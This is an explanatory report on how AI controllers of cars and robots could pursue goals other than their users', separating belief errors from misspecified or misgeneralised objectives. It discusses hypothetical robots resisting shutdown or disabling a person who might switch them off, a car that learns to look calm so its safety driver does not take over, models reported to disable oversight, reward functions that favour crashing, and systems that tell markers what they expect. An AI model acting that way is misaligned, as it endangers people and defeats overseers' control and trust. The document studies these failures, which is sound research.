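# Whether AI systems that make physical decisions could pursue goals other than their users', and how it would show

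## How machines make physical decisions, and what it means for one to go wrong

Software now steers taxis, moves robot arms and legs, and opens and shuts valves in industrial plants. Each command it sends is a physical decision, meaning a machine's choice that moves matter or people. A controller is the software that turns sensor data and a goal into these commands. It uses laser measurements, stored maps and forecasts that its user cannot see. It can therefore do something the user neither asked for nor expected, sometimes while a person is in the machine's way.

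That is the public worry, and some real events support it. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), a rider describes a robotaxi (a taxi without a driver) driving through cones into a highway construction zone and speeding up. Most people who voice the worry seem to have breakdown in mind. In the AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), drivers named malfunction more often than any other concern, at every level of automation. Many of the 41 people interviewed for *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) wanted confirmation that the car perceives its surroundings, and wanted to understand the reasons for its decisions. In a small survey for *What's Happening* (2025), 21 of 30 participants felt uneasy when they could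 not make sense of a self-driving car's behaviour. None of these answers distinguishes a machine that has its facts wrong from one that is pursuing a different goal, and a rider could not tell which was the case from an unexplained swerve alone.

### From sensor to steering wheel

A controller repeats a loop in which it senses, estimates the state of the world, predicts what others will do, plans, and acts. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, has published a fairly detailed account of its loop.

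A machine that makes physical decisions starts by sensing its surroundings. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar (a laser scanner) captures the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings, cameras read street signs and traffic-light colours, and radar tracks speed and works through the rain, fog and dust that blind a camera. The controller combines these streams into an estimate of which objects are present, where they are and how they move. A detailed stored map also feeds the estimate, which frees computing power for whatever is new on the road that day. A slower vision-language model, a neural network that takes in pictures and text, adds hints about scenes the rest of the system rarely encounters. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead when the lanes are physically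 clear. The hint prompts the car to turn around or take another route, which would seem unexplained to a passenger who hadn't seen the fire.

From the estimated objects the controller forecasts where each pedestrian, cyclist and car will be over the next few seconds, often as a spread of probabilities. Then it plans. Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, describe a planner simple enough to follow on paper. At each step it draws a batch of random variations on its current plan, rolls each one forward through a model of how the car moves, and adds up a cost:

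cost = a × (distance from the reference path) + b × (difference from the reference speed) + c × (steering angle) + (control effort) + (collision risk)

The letters are weights. A large b makes the car return to its set speed quickly, and a large c makes it tend to go straight. The planner averages all the variations, and each counts in proportion to exp(−(S − S_min)/β), where S is its cost, S_min is the lowest cost in the batch, and β is a constant that sets how much more the low-cost plans count than the high-cost ones. The car carries out only the first command of the averaged plan, and then the loop repeats with new data. Waymo adds a separate validation layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it.

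The collision risk in that cost is calculated from the estimate and the forecast, so it is a claim about the world and can be false. The weights specify what matters and how much, and sensor data can't correct them.

How easily an engineer can look at the two separately depends on the design. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the traditional car as a chain of modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, each with a clear task and failures that are relatively easy to interpret. But the connections between modules are brittle, and developers have moved toward "end-to-end" systems that learn the whole path from sensor data to driving. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering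 commands. Waymo told Axios that purely end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar, though one would expect a competitor with a different design to say this. The two designs are less distinct than their labels suggest, since the survey finds that many systems sold as end-to-end still keep readable intermediate layers such as object lists or maps of occupied space.

### Where the objective comes from

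A controller's objective is whatever its choices in fact favour, however that objective arose, and the controller need not want it. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, treat a goal as a summary description of what an entity is trying to achieve, and they apply the word to machines wherever that is useful. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) likewise doesn't require a system to have an internal representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue one.

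Engineers can write the objective down. The planner that serves as the expert in *QuAD* (2024) has hand-tuned penalties for hitting other road users, following too closely, accelerating harshly, straying from the centre line, leaving the lane and making too little progress. Such a list is hard to get right because engineers have to turn the answers to difficult questions about driving into terms and weights. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, recalls such questions from six years of working one day a week at Waymo: what passenger comfort is, how to drive without frightening people, and when a car may cross a double line. Crossing is illegal in California, Dragan notes, but sometimes one wants the car to do it anyway.

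A controller can also be trained. In imitation learning, a network learns to reproduce demonstrations. PilotNet, the modern reference point for this method, learned to steer from recordings of human drivers. In reinforcement learning, the controller tries different actions and receives rewards or penalties. Waymo does this in simulation, where a second AI system, the Critic, checks for bad driving, including rough turns and uncomfortable braking as well as safety and traffic law violations. Hand-written and learned methods can also be combined. The learned planners in *QuAD* imitate the hand-tuned expert, so a badly chosen weight in the expert would affect its demonstrations and then the network trained on them, where nobody could read the weight off as a number.

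The most recent route is an instruction in ordinary language. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's version controlling a humanoid robot. The robot hears a request to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf, walks to the table, picks up the can and puts it in the bin. A separate reasoning model breaks long tasks into steps for it and, in one of the company's safety tests, has to refuse unsafe commands. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces a more capable successor, which the company released in November.

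Instructions rarely specify the whole objective. In the Delft system of Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, a language model turns remarks like "Please be quick" or "I am feeling dizzy" into whole numbers from 1 to 10, which rescale the weights in the cost above. The rider gets a description of the change in everyday language and has to confirm it. The engineers fixed one weight that the rider can't change, a very large penalty that applies once the estimated probability of a collision passes 0.05.

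### Error and misaligned objective

A system makes an error when it aims at what people intended but fails because it misjudges the state of the world or acts clumsily. It has a misaligned objective when it competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. Both have subtypes, and a single hypothetical case can illustrate them all.

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building. Its designers want it to be quick and never to block a fire exit, but one evening somebody finds it parked across one.

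Perhaps the robot's floor plan predates a renovation and shows blank wall where the door now is. The robot gives exits the importance its designers wanted, but its estimate is false, which makes this a belief error. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger example, in which an AI agent running a power grid has no information that a transmission line needs maintenance and burns the line out by overloading it.

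The robot could instead have a capability failure. Its floor plan is correct and it plans to pull clear of the door, but its controller cannot manage a tight reverse turn in a narrow corridor, so the robot jams against the frame.

A robot with a correct map and flawless driving may still block an exit if its designers set its penalties badly. Suppose they penalise both blocking an exit and every second of delay, but set the penalty for blocking too low. Stopping across the door saves forty seconds on the next run, so the robot stops there. It has a misspecified objective, one that its designers wrote down wrongly. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) relays two other ways this can happen. The designers may pick the wrong property to stand for the right concept (they penalise covering the painted floor marking, and the robot stops just past the paint, still in the way),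 or they may pick the right property and apply it too narrowly (the penalty covers the ground floor only). Cases like these lie behind the suggestion in Brookings' commentary *The HAL dilemma* (2025) that obedience may be more dangerous than rebellion.

In the last version, nobody wrote anything down wrongly. The robot learned its job by reward in buildings where every drop-off point had a green sign above it. "Stop under the green sign" and "stop at the drop-off point" earned the same reward throughout training, and the network learned the first. In this building the green sign marks the fire exit, so the robot stops there. It has a misgeneralised objective, meaning one that matched the intended objective in training but doesn't match it here. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how such an agent might still avoid obstacles competently but navigate to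 the wrong place.

The two failures look much the same to whoever finds the robot, but they need very different repairs. A new floor plan fixes the robot that had an old one. The robot that undervalues exits will use the new plan to find more doorways where it can save time. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the general point that a better model of the world can make matters worse when the goal is biased, because the system plans more competently toward the wrong end. Incompetence causes accidents, whereas a capable system with a wrong goal can use its skill to reach dangerous states that an incompetent system would not reach.

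Not all researchers draw the line here. Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and say it has made a mistake if it did not know. They count even a learned, instinctive bias as "knowing", but the test is still hard to apply to a planner that adds up costs and has no representation of anyone's intent. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) quotes two other definitions. Ngo and Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective, while Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises specifically from problems with a system's objectives. The same work points out that a system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned in the weak sense. So would a car that weights smooth braking slightly too heavily. Every car on the road probably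 has some such flaw, so the label alone is no guide to how serious a flaw is.

The consistency of a machine's failures may help distinguish mistakes from the pursuit of a wrong goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's error into bias, the part that recurs from run to run, and variance, the part that changes, and calls the share due to variance "error-incoherence". A high share suggests that the machine fails in scattered ways, more like an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A low share is less conclusive, because a mistake can also recur. The robot with the outdated floor plan, for example, will park across the same door every night.

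For systems that take instructions in language, there may be no sharp line between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a collection of reported incidents with AI agents, describes that line as inherently blurred in current models, and its scoring treats unclear cases as ordinary error. It argues that ordinary error becomes a less plausible explanation for some kinds of behaviour as models get more capable.

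### Whose goals count

So far, "intended" has meant intended by the designers, but a robotaxi's designers, owner, rider and regulator, and the bystanders it passes, want different things. If a rider who is late for a flight tells the car to do 50 in a 30 zone and it stays at 30, it is going against its user's wishes. But its designers meant it to do this, the regulator requires it, and the people on the pavement depend on it.

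Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's regardless of the effect on others, from social alignment, which takes into account everyone the system affects. They use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls the system. In a robotaxi the operator is the company, so the refusal can be consistent with direct alignment. In a car that the rider owns and controls, the refusal gives up some direct alignment for the sake of social alignment. Misalignment usually means that a machine's objective differs from the one the people responsible for it intended, and neither case fits that definition.

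Obeying a person's wishes can lead to a worse outcome than disobeying them. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) uses the example of a person who is very averse to being late to show how an AI system might act recklessly in pursuit of a cautious-sounding goal. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relation among four parties (the AI agent, the user, the developer and society) and counts a system as misaligned if it disproportionately favours one to another's detriment. By that definition, a robotaxi that took slower streets to save its company the tolls would be misaligned. Its rider would be right to suspect that the car was serving someone else's goal, in this case the company's. Because the controller would be working as designed, this would be a dispute between people, which is a different problem from a machine whose objective no longer matches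 what anyone intended.

Deliberate misuse and hacking are also separate, because a person supplies the harmful aim, by ordering the machine to do damage or by breaking into its software. Shah and colleagues treat misuse as a distinct risk area with its own remedies, such as restricting who has access.

With this many parties, almost any bad outcome is contrary to what somebody wanted. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that harm alone therefore cannot establish misalignment. Großmann adds that an aligned system may cause harm by accident, a misaligned one may cause none, and an intention reconstructed after the event will fit nearly any failure. The proposed remedy is to set the target before the event, much as negligence law judges an act by what one could have known at the time. For cars and delivery robots, much of the target is already set by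 traffic law, building codes, design documents and the operator's own rules, and the parked robot can be judged by those. But we cannot tell from them which of its four histories is true, and watching it park again may not help, since more than one goal can produce the same behaviour.

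## Theory: how a machine's goal could come to differ, and why its behaviour may not reveal it

A machine's goal can come to differ from the intended one in three main ways. Its designers may specify the goal wrongly, its training may fail to distinguish the intended goal from another, or its task may make a further goal useful, such as staying switched on. Researchers have worked out how each could happen and what it would require. They have also proved that someone who only watches the machine may be unable to tell whether it has a wrong goal or a false belief, no matter how long they watch.

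### Wrong numbers in the formula

In reinforcement learning, designers usually write the objective as a reward function, a formula that gives the controller points for what happens at each moment. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked the reward functions in 19 papers on self-driving cars and studied ten of them in detail. They worked out what kind of driving would score best under these functions, and did not assess how well each car learned.

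A drive's return is the total of its points, and training searches for the behaviour with the highest average return. Knox and colleagues compared the return of a car that does everything right until it crashes halfway to its destination with that of a car that stays parked. They presume that anyone with a stake would prefer the parked car. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash the higher return.

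The reward function published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, shows how a machine's goal could come to differ from its users'. It gives one point per metre of progress and deducts at most 0.00002 points for collision damage, so a total wreck cancels out only 0.02 millimetres of progress. Knox and colleagues calculate that, on a one-kilometre route, a drive that ends in a crash scores 501 points, staying parked scores zero and completing the drive scores 1,003. A car that could drive perfectly would therefore gain nothing by crashing. But no real car drives perfectly, so the weights determine how much risk is worth taking to keep moving.

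That risk can be calculated. Let s be the share of trips that succeed. Driving and staying parked are equally good, according to the reward function, when

return(parked) = s × return(success) + (1 − s) × return(crash)

One of the ten papers trained a car to cross intersections. Its reward function takes off 0.01 points for every step of 0.2 seconds, takes off 10 for a collision and gives 1 for reaching the far side. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes four seconds, and that a car that never moves runs into the 20-second time limit. The three returns are then:

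- success: (20 × −0.01) + 1 = 0.8
- crash halfway: (10 × −0.01) − 10 = −10.1
- parked: 100 × −0.01 = −1

Solving for s gives (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1), or about 0.835. At that rate the car completes about five crossings for each crash. A crossing is roughly 20 metres long, so, counting the half crossing that ends in the crash, the car travels 0.11 kilometres per collision. This reward function therefore favours driving for any car that crashes less often than that. To keep the car parked unless it could average 100,000 kilometres between crashes, the designers would have to raise the penalty from 10 to about nine million.

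None of the nine functions required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The most cautious of them would have approved a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

A low penalty can help early in training, because a car that has barely started to learn crashes constantly. If the penalty is too high, the car may correctly learn that its best option is never to move. Knox and colleagues accept this and suggest starting with a car that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty step by step until it reaches its proper value. All eight research teams that described their process had instead adjusted the formula by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. Weights chosen that way reflect what made training work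 in one simulator, and may have little to do with how bad a crash is.

Another common flaw was to reward habits instead of results. At least 13 of the 19 functions added or subtracted points for behaviour such as keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking, or staying out of other lanes. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. One team noticed that its racing car never took the best line through the track because the reward favoured staying in the middle. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

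All of these are research papers from 2021 or earlier, and most of the cars existed only in simulators. A company can choose its own weights and can also put a separate safety check between the planner and the wheels, as Waymo does. So the survey is weak evidence about cars in service. It is better evidence that competent engineers can write a badly wrong objective without noticing, because the flaw is hard to see in the formula until someone does the calculation.

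### The right rewards and the wrong lesson

Even if the designers avoid all this and reward exactly what they want, training can still produce a machine with a different objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) reviews the standard reasons why a trained model falls short of the best possible one. The network may be too small to represent the best behaviour, or the search for it may stop early. Both are capability failures, which make the machine worse at pursuing its objective but don't change the objective. The training cases are also only a sample of the world, and this does change the objective, because far more functions fit the sample than fit the world and nothing in the sample identifies the right one. For example, a vision model trained on ordinary photographs of insects may learn to associate insects with foliage and then fail when an insect appears against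 an unusual background.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally state the same problem for goals. Their statement has two conditions, where U is the intended objective and V is some rival objective.

- The training environment is *ambiguous* between U and V if, in every training condition, exactly the same behaviours are best for both.
- V *diverges substantially* from U if there is some other condition in which every behaviour that is best for V is very bad by the standard of U.

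If both conditions hold and the training method may produce any machine that does as well as possible in training, it may produce one that competently pursues V when circumstances change.

The proof describes such a machine, which always does what is best for V. In the training conditions, whatever is best for V is also best for U, so the machine gets every point a perfectly aligned one would. A training method that uses only the points therefore has no basis for changing it. In the new condition, the machine still does what is best for V, but it does very badly by the standard of U.

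The parcel robot that stops under green signs fits this description. Following the sign was never wrong during its training, so the designers had no reason to withhold a reward. Its training needed to include a building with the sign in a different place. A million more runs in the same buildings wouldn't have helped, and neither would a more careful reward function.

The lemma proves that a machine with the wrong goal is possible, but not how likely it is. It also assumes that training does not favour any one machine among those that score equally well, which is not true of real networks. Maier and colleagues point out that deep learning favours simple features. That could make the wrong goal more likely here, because a patch of green is simpler to detect than a place where people want their parcels. In another task, the intended goal might be the simpler one.

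*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that a few training cases that distinguish the intended goal from another may not be enough to teach the intended one. Its example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner nearly always scores as well as going to the cheese. The theorem can also be illustrated with the parcel robot. Suppose its score in each building runs from 0 to 1, and one training building in a thousand has its green sign away from the drop-off point. A robot that follows the sign everywhere loses at most 0.001 from its average score. Training never reaches perfection, and if it stops once the score is within 0.001 of the best possible, it may produce this robot. If the robot then works in a city where half the buildings have the sign elsewhere, and following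 the sign in those buildings lowers its score by more than 0.8 each time, its average score will be more than 0.4 below the best possible, even though its training score was nearly perfect.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose using a second program to search for the situations where the machine has the most regret, and training the machine on those instead of on random ones. Regret is the gap between the best possible score in a situation and the score the machine got. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the program keeps placing the cheese away from the corner until the mouse stops ignoring it. They prove that an idealised version of this training rules out misgeneralisation in every situation the program can generate. In their experiments, existing versions reduced misgeneralisation but didn't always remove it. The guarantee requires that the developers' simulator can produce the situations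 that would reveal a wrong goal, and that the reward is correct in them. Both are difficult to achieve for road traffic. For example, the search can't find roadworks at night in the rain if the simulator doesn't include them.

### Goals that serve other goals

An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that such goals would arise in almost any efficient goal-directed system. Whatever its main goal, the system would tend to make itself more efficient, protect the goal from changes, gather resources and avoid shutdown, even if nobody programmed it to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later argued that a system would tend to preserve itself because it is still running in nearly every future where its goal is achieved.

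Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates the argument with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. In a 2019 exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he presented this as a decision problem. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Russell says it is simply mathematics that the best plan must include pressing the button.

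In the problem as stated, Russell's robot does better by pressing the button. Let the coffee be worth V and the chance of a switch-off be q. If the robot leaves the button alone, it can expect (1 − q) × V. If it presses the button, it gets V, which is more whenever q is above zero. But suppose the objective also includes a penalty K for disabling a person. Pressing is then better only if q × V is greater than K. With a one per cent chance of a switch-off, coffee worth 10 and a penalty of 1,000, the robot would lose 1,000 to gain 0.1. So Russell's robot is dangerous because its objective leaves the person out, which makes it a case of misspecification as well. Including the person does not remove every problem. A robot that would never harm anyone might still gain by taking a corridor where nobody can reach its switch, unless the designers had penalised that too.

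Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that the robot would stop trying to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee. That is right for a single errand, but it is less reassuring for a robotaxi that always has another fare or a controller that runs a water plant all year. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* likewise links these tendencies to goals that a system pursues over long periods in particular environments.

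Philosophers have mostly questioned the inference that an agent is likely to pursue a goal because it would be useful. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that an agent usually has a set of goals, and that self-preservation can help with one of them without helping with the set as a whole. For example, avoiding shutdown could help a delivery robot bring parcels but conflict with its goal of obeying the building's staff. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow found that agents with randomly chosen desires would only be biased toward instrumental goals, not guaranteed to pursue them. He did find a bias toward protecting one's desires and keeping options open.

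*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats self-preservation, resources and information as forms of power, because each increases an agent's ability to achieve its goals. But *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that a tendency to seek some power does not establish a tendency to seek a catastrophic amount. It points out that most people want some money, but very few want permanent control over humanity. In a car or a warehouse robot, even a little power-seeking would be worrying, such as steering away from a person who was trying to stop it.

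Many of the machines that make physical decisions today could not avoid shutdown on purpose. The planner of Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, for example, simulates possible paths and scores each one. Nothing in the simulation represents whether the car is on or off, so the planner can't score a path higher because it makes shutdown less likely. Badly chosen weights in the scoring could still make it drive into a closed lane, but it would not do so to keep an engineer from switching it off.

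This reply is strongest for planners that people wrote by hand. A controller trained by reward can learn to avoid shutdown without representing it, as long as avoiding it earned points. One of the driving reward functions surveyed by Knox and colleagues awards up to one point for each tenth of a second at the right speed, and the run ends if the car hits something, passes a red light or strays too far from its path. Because the car can't collect more points after a run ends, it learns to avoid whatever ends the run. That is desirable here, since only bad driving does.

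Now suppose that runs also ended whenever a safety driver took over. The same sum would favour anything that made takeovers rarer, which could be safer driving or driving that only looked calm to the safety driver. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* reports a similar concern from research on off-switches, that systems trained in ways that reward continued operation may seem cooperative but still have an incentive to resist intervention. The car could learn to avoid takeovers only if they happened in training and its behaviour affected how often they happened.

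General-purpose models, by contrast, can represent their own shutdown, because they have learned from huge amounts of text about computers, switches and unfinished jobs. A model that directs a robot or a plant for hours at a time may also be able to affect whether it is shut down, for example by sending the robot to another floor or changing a setting. Two of the conditions in Russell's problem can therefore hold. Researchers disagree about whether such models also meet the third condition, which is having an objective that makes those actions worth taking.

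Maier and colleagues think that strong optimisation would produce such an objective by default, because oversight blocks some ways of scoring well, so training would favour systems that resist it. They argue for limiting how far developers optimise general-purpose AI, and their argument applies only when the objective is flawed and the optimisation pressure is strong. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* contrasts LeCun's 2019 dismissal of these fears with later laboratory findings, including models that tried to disable oversight. It adds that researchers had designed most of the scenarios to make such behaviour more likely. Even so, nobody can now say that these models lack any means of representing the problem, as a path planner does.

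In robots that pair a reasoning model with a narrower movement controller, the reply about path planners applies only to the controller. The theory of instrumental goals would do little to explain why such a robot jerked its arm, but it might help explain why the robot chose to begin its round on a floor where nobody could switch it off.

### Two cars and a closed lane

Suppose a car is driving behind a truck that is shedding gravel, and the car moves into the next lane, which is closed for roadworks. An investigator wants to know why it did so.

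In this example, staying behind the truck carries a penalty of 10. Moving over carries no penalty if the next lane is open and a penalty of C if it is closed. The car estimates the probability that the lane is closed at p, and moves over when p × C is below 10. Its designers intended C to be 1,000, so the car should move over only if p is below one per cent. On this road the cones were in plain view, and a sound reading of the sensor data would have given a p of 0.9.

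| | Estimate p | Weight C | Cost of moving | What the car does | With p corrected to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 0.005 | 1,000 | 5 | Moves | Cost 900, stays |
| Car B | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | Moves | Cost 9, moves |

Car A has a belief error. It weighs a closed lane as its designers intended, but it has not registered the cones. Car B has registered the cones but has a misaligned objective, which treats driving into roadworks as about as bad as staying behind some gravel. Both cars take the same path at the same moment and put a road worker behind the cones in the same danger.

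A third car might have the right p and the right C but mistake the gravel for falling concrete and set the penalty for staying at 2,000. It would also move, because 900 is less than 2,000.

Watching the cars for longer will sometimes tell them apart. If glare from the sun caused car A's low estimate, car A will behave properly at the next closure, whereas car B will drive into that one too. But if car A has a permanent fault that makes it underestimate every closure by a factor of 180, its cost of moving is always (true p / 180) × 1,000, or about 5.56 × true p. A car with perfect estimates and a weight of 1,000 / 180 would calculate the same cost for every lane. The two cars would make the same choice whatever the cost of staying, so no number of recorded drives could show which had the wrong goal.

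Even an observer who knows an AI's goal for certain may be unable to predict what it will do, because its beliefs may remain hidden. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and aims for the best average result. It has correctly learned the effects of both treatments and how those effects are associated with blood pressure. Then another drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at one value. The paper gives two models of the underlying causes that agree on everything observed so far. Under one, the first treatment would now succeed in 20 per cent of patients and the second in 80 per cent. Under the other, the figures are 80 and 40. The AI could be using either model, so nobody can tell from its record which treatment it will choose.

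Their general result is less pessimistic than the example, because an observer can use a competent system's past behaviour to partly predict what it will do in new conditions, and can sometimes prove that it will not make a particular choice. This tends to be easier if the new condition was common in the old data. For instance, a car's record on ordinary wet roads is a better guide to how it will drive on the next wet road than on a flooded one.

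### Any behaviour fits any goal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves the strongest result of this kind. The paper is about how a computer might infer what people want from what they do, but the mathematics applies equally to a machine. The observer in the proof knows what the agent does in every situation, and tries to divide this behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, so it contains the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. Car A's poor estimates would belong to its planner, and car B's low weight to its reward function.

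The theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof is that one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever reward function it receives, including the one in question.

Driving into roadworks is consistent with a goal of hitting road workers, but equally consistent with a goal of protecting them if the car's planner doesn't use that goal to choose actions. If the observer knew that the car always chose the best action for its goal, watching it in enough different environments could identify the goal, except for its scale, which doesn't affect the car's choices. Without that knowledge, more watching doesn't help, because the observer in the theorem has already seen all of the car's behaviour.

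A planner that ignores its goal is obviously a silly explanation, and the natural response is to prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both the planner and the reward function. The silly explanations turn out to be among the shortest there are. To see why, note that anyone who has an explanation can recover the behaviour from it by running the planner on the reward function. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. And it takes only a few extra lines to turn that description into a silly explanation:

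- Every outcome is worth zero, and the planner always produces this behaviour.
- The agent gets a point for each thing it in fact does, and the planner picks whichever action gives the most points at once.
- The agent loses a point for each thing it in fact does, and the planner picks whichever action gives the fewest.

Any explanation can also be inverted by reversing the sign of the reward function and adding an instruction to the planner to reverse it back. The behaviour stays the same and the program hardly grows. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a car that is trying to avoid the road workers from one that is trying to hit them but plans in exactly the wrong direction.

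Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is much longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify many human biases. This may not hold for simple machines. The shortest description of a hand-written planner's behaviour might well be its own source code, with the true weights in it. Ranking explanations by simplicity would then put the true one near the top, but the upside-down version would be there too. All of these results also assume that explanations are written in a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one can make any explanation arbitrarily short.

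People nevertheless work out each other's aims, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong, and that nobody could have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Investigators likewise assume that engineers built a car to avoid collisions, so when it hits something they first look for a fault in what it detected. This is a sensible starting point, but investigators can't use it to establish whether the engineers succeeded in giving the car that goal, because they have already assumed so.

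### Looking inside

Engineers can inspect the machine's software, which the observer in the theorem cannot do, and for some designs this removes most of the difficulty. In a car with separate modules, C is a number in a file, p is an entry in a log, and the planner is a program that anyone with access can read, so nobody has to consider every conceivable planner. The engineers can also set p to 0.9, leave everything else unchanged and run the recorded drive again, which is called a counterfactual replay. Car A then stays behind the truck, and car B still moves over. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees how the agent responds to every outside situation but not how it responds to a changed number inside its software.

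A network that turns camera images directly into steering has no entry labelled p and no file that contains C. Engineers can edit the images to make the cones larger, but if the car then stays in its lane, they learn something slightly different from what they learned from car A, because larger cones might have raised the network's estimate that the lane was closed, or the network might have learned to keep away from large orange objects. Systems with readable layers between camera and steering fall between these two cases, and how much a replay can show depends on what those layers contain.

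One could also ask a machine that uses language what its goal is. Friedl and colleagues developed their account of misgeneralisation to study this idea. Developers can reward a system for correct answers, but as long as the markers make no mistakes, a system that says what it believes earns the same reward as one that says what the markers will accept. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the markers would make mistakes in some situation outside the training set, training that judges a system only by its behaviour cannot guarantee that the system will be honest. The result is worse if the markers already make mistakes during training, in a pattern the system can learn. Under the theorem's assumptions, every system that scores as well as possible then gives the markers the answers they expect.

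One of their examples is a drone that streams its laser measurements to a human operator. The operator receives the same data as the drone but can't interpret it, and so can't check what the drone reports about the objects around it. The passenger in car B is in a similar position. If the car explained that the next lane had looked open, that explanation would itself be more behaviour, and somebody would have to compare it with the estimate of 0.9 in the log.

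## Experiments on trained controllers and robots

Researchers who train a controller know what they rewarded, whereas a crash investigator has to work out what the car was trying to do. Researchers can also change one feature of a test and keep the rest the same. If the controller then fails, they can check whether it has lost its skill or is using it for something else. They have done this with video-game agents, simulated cars and robot arms.

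### The coin and the maze

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports the first demonstrations. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train agents to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points only for touching a coin. A program generates new levels, so the agent has to learn to play rather than memorise a route. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, against a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to random places within the agent's reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

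The trained agent could still get past the obstacles to reach the end, and the researchers measured separately how often it died or got stuck. Counting coins alone would have hidden the problem, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. In a repeat of the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the coin 55.5 per cent of the time. The trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, and even that difference may just reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

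The agent might have learned to move right, or it might have learned to go to the wall at the end of the level. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, so "move right" fits better. This type of training also produces a critic, a second network output that estimates how many points each situation is worth. The critic valued the end of the level highly whether or not a coin was there, and its estimate peaked just before the wall. An engineer who inferred the agent's objective from its critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

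Experiments in mazes gave similar results. A simulated mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, trained to find a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89 per cent of 102 trials. This was a mistake only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and the agent could not have learned which mattered from its training.

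In a third task, the agent learned to value keys, which were useful only for opening chests. It earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to pick up the keys in its own inventory display.

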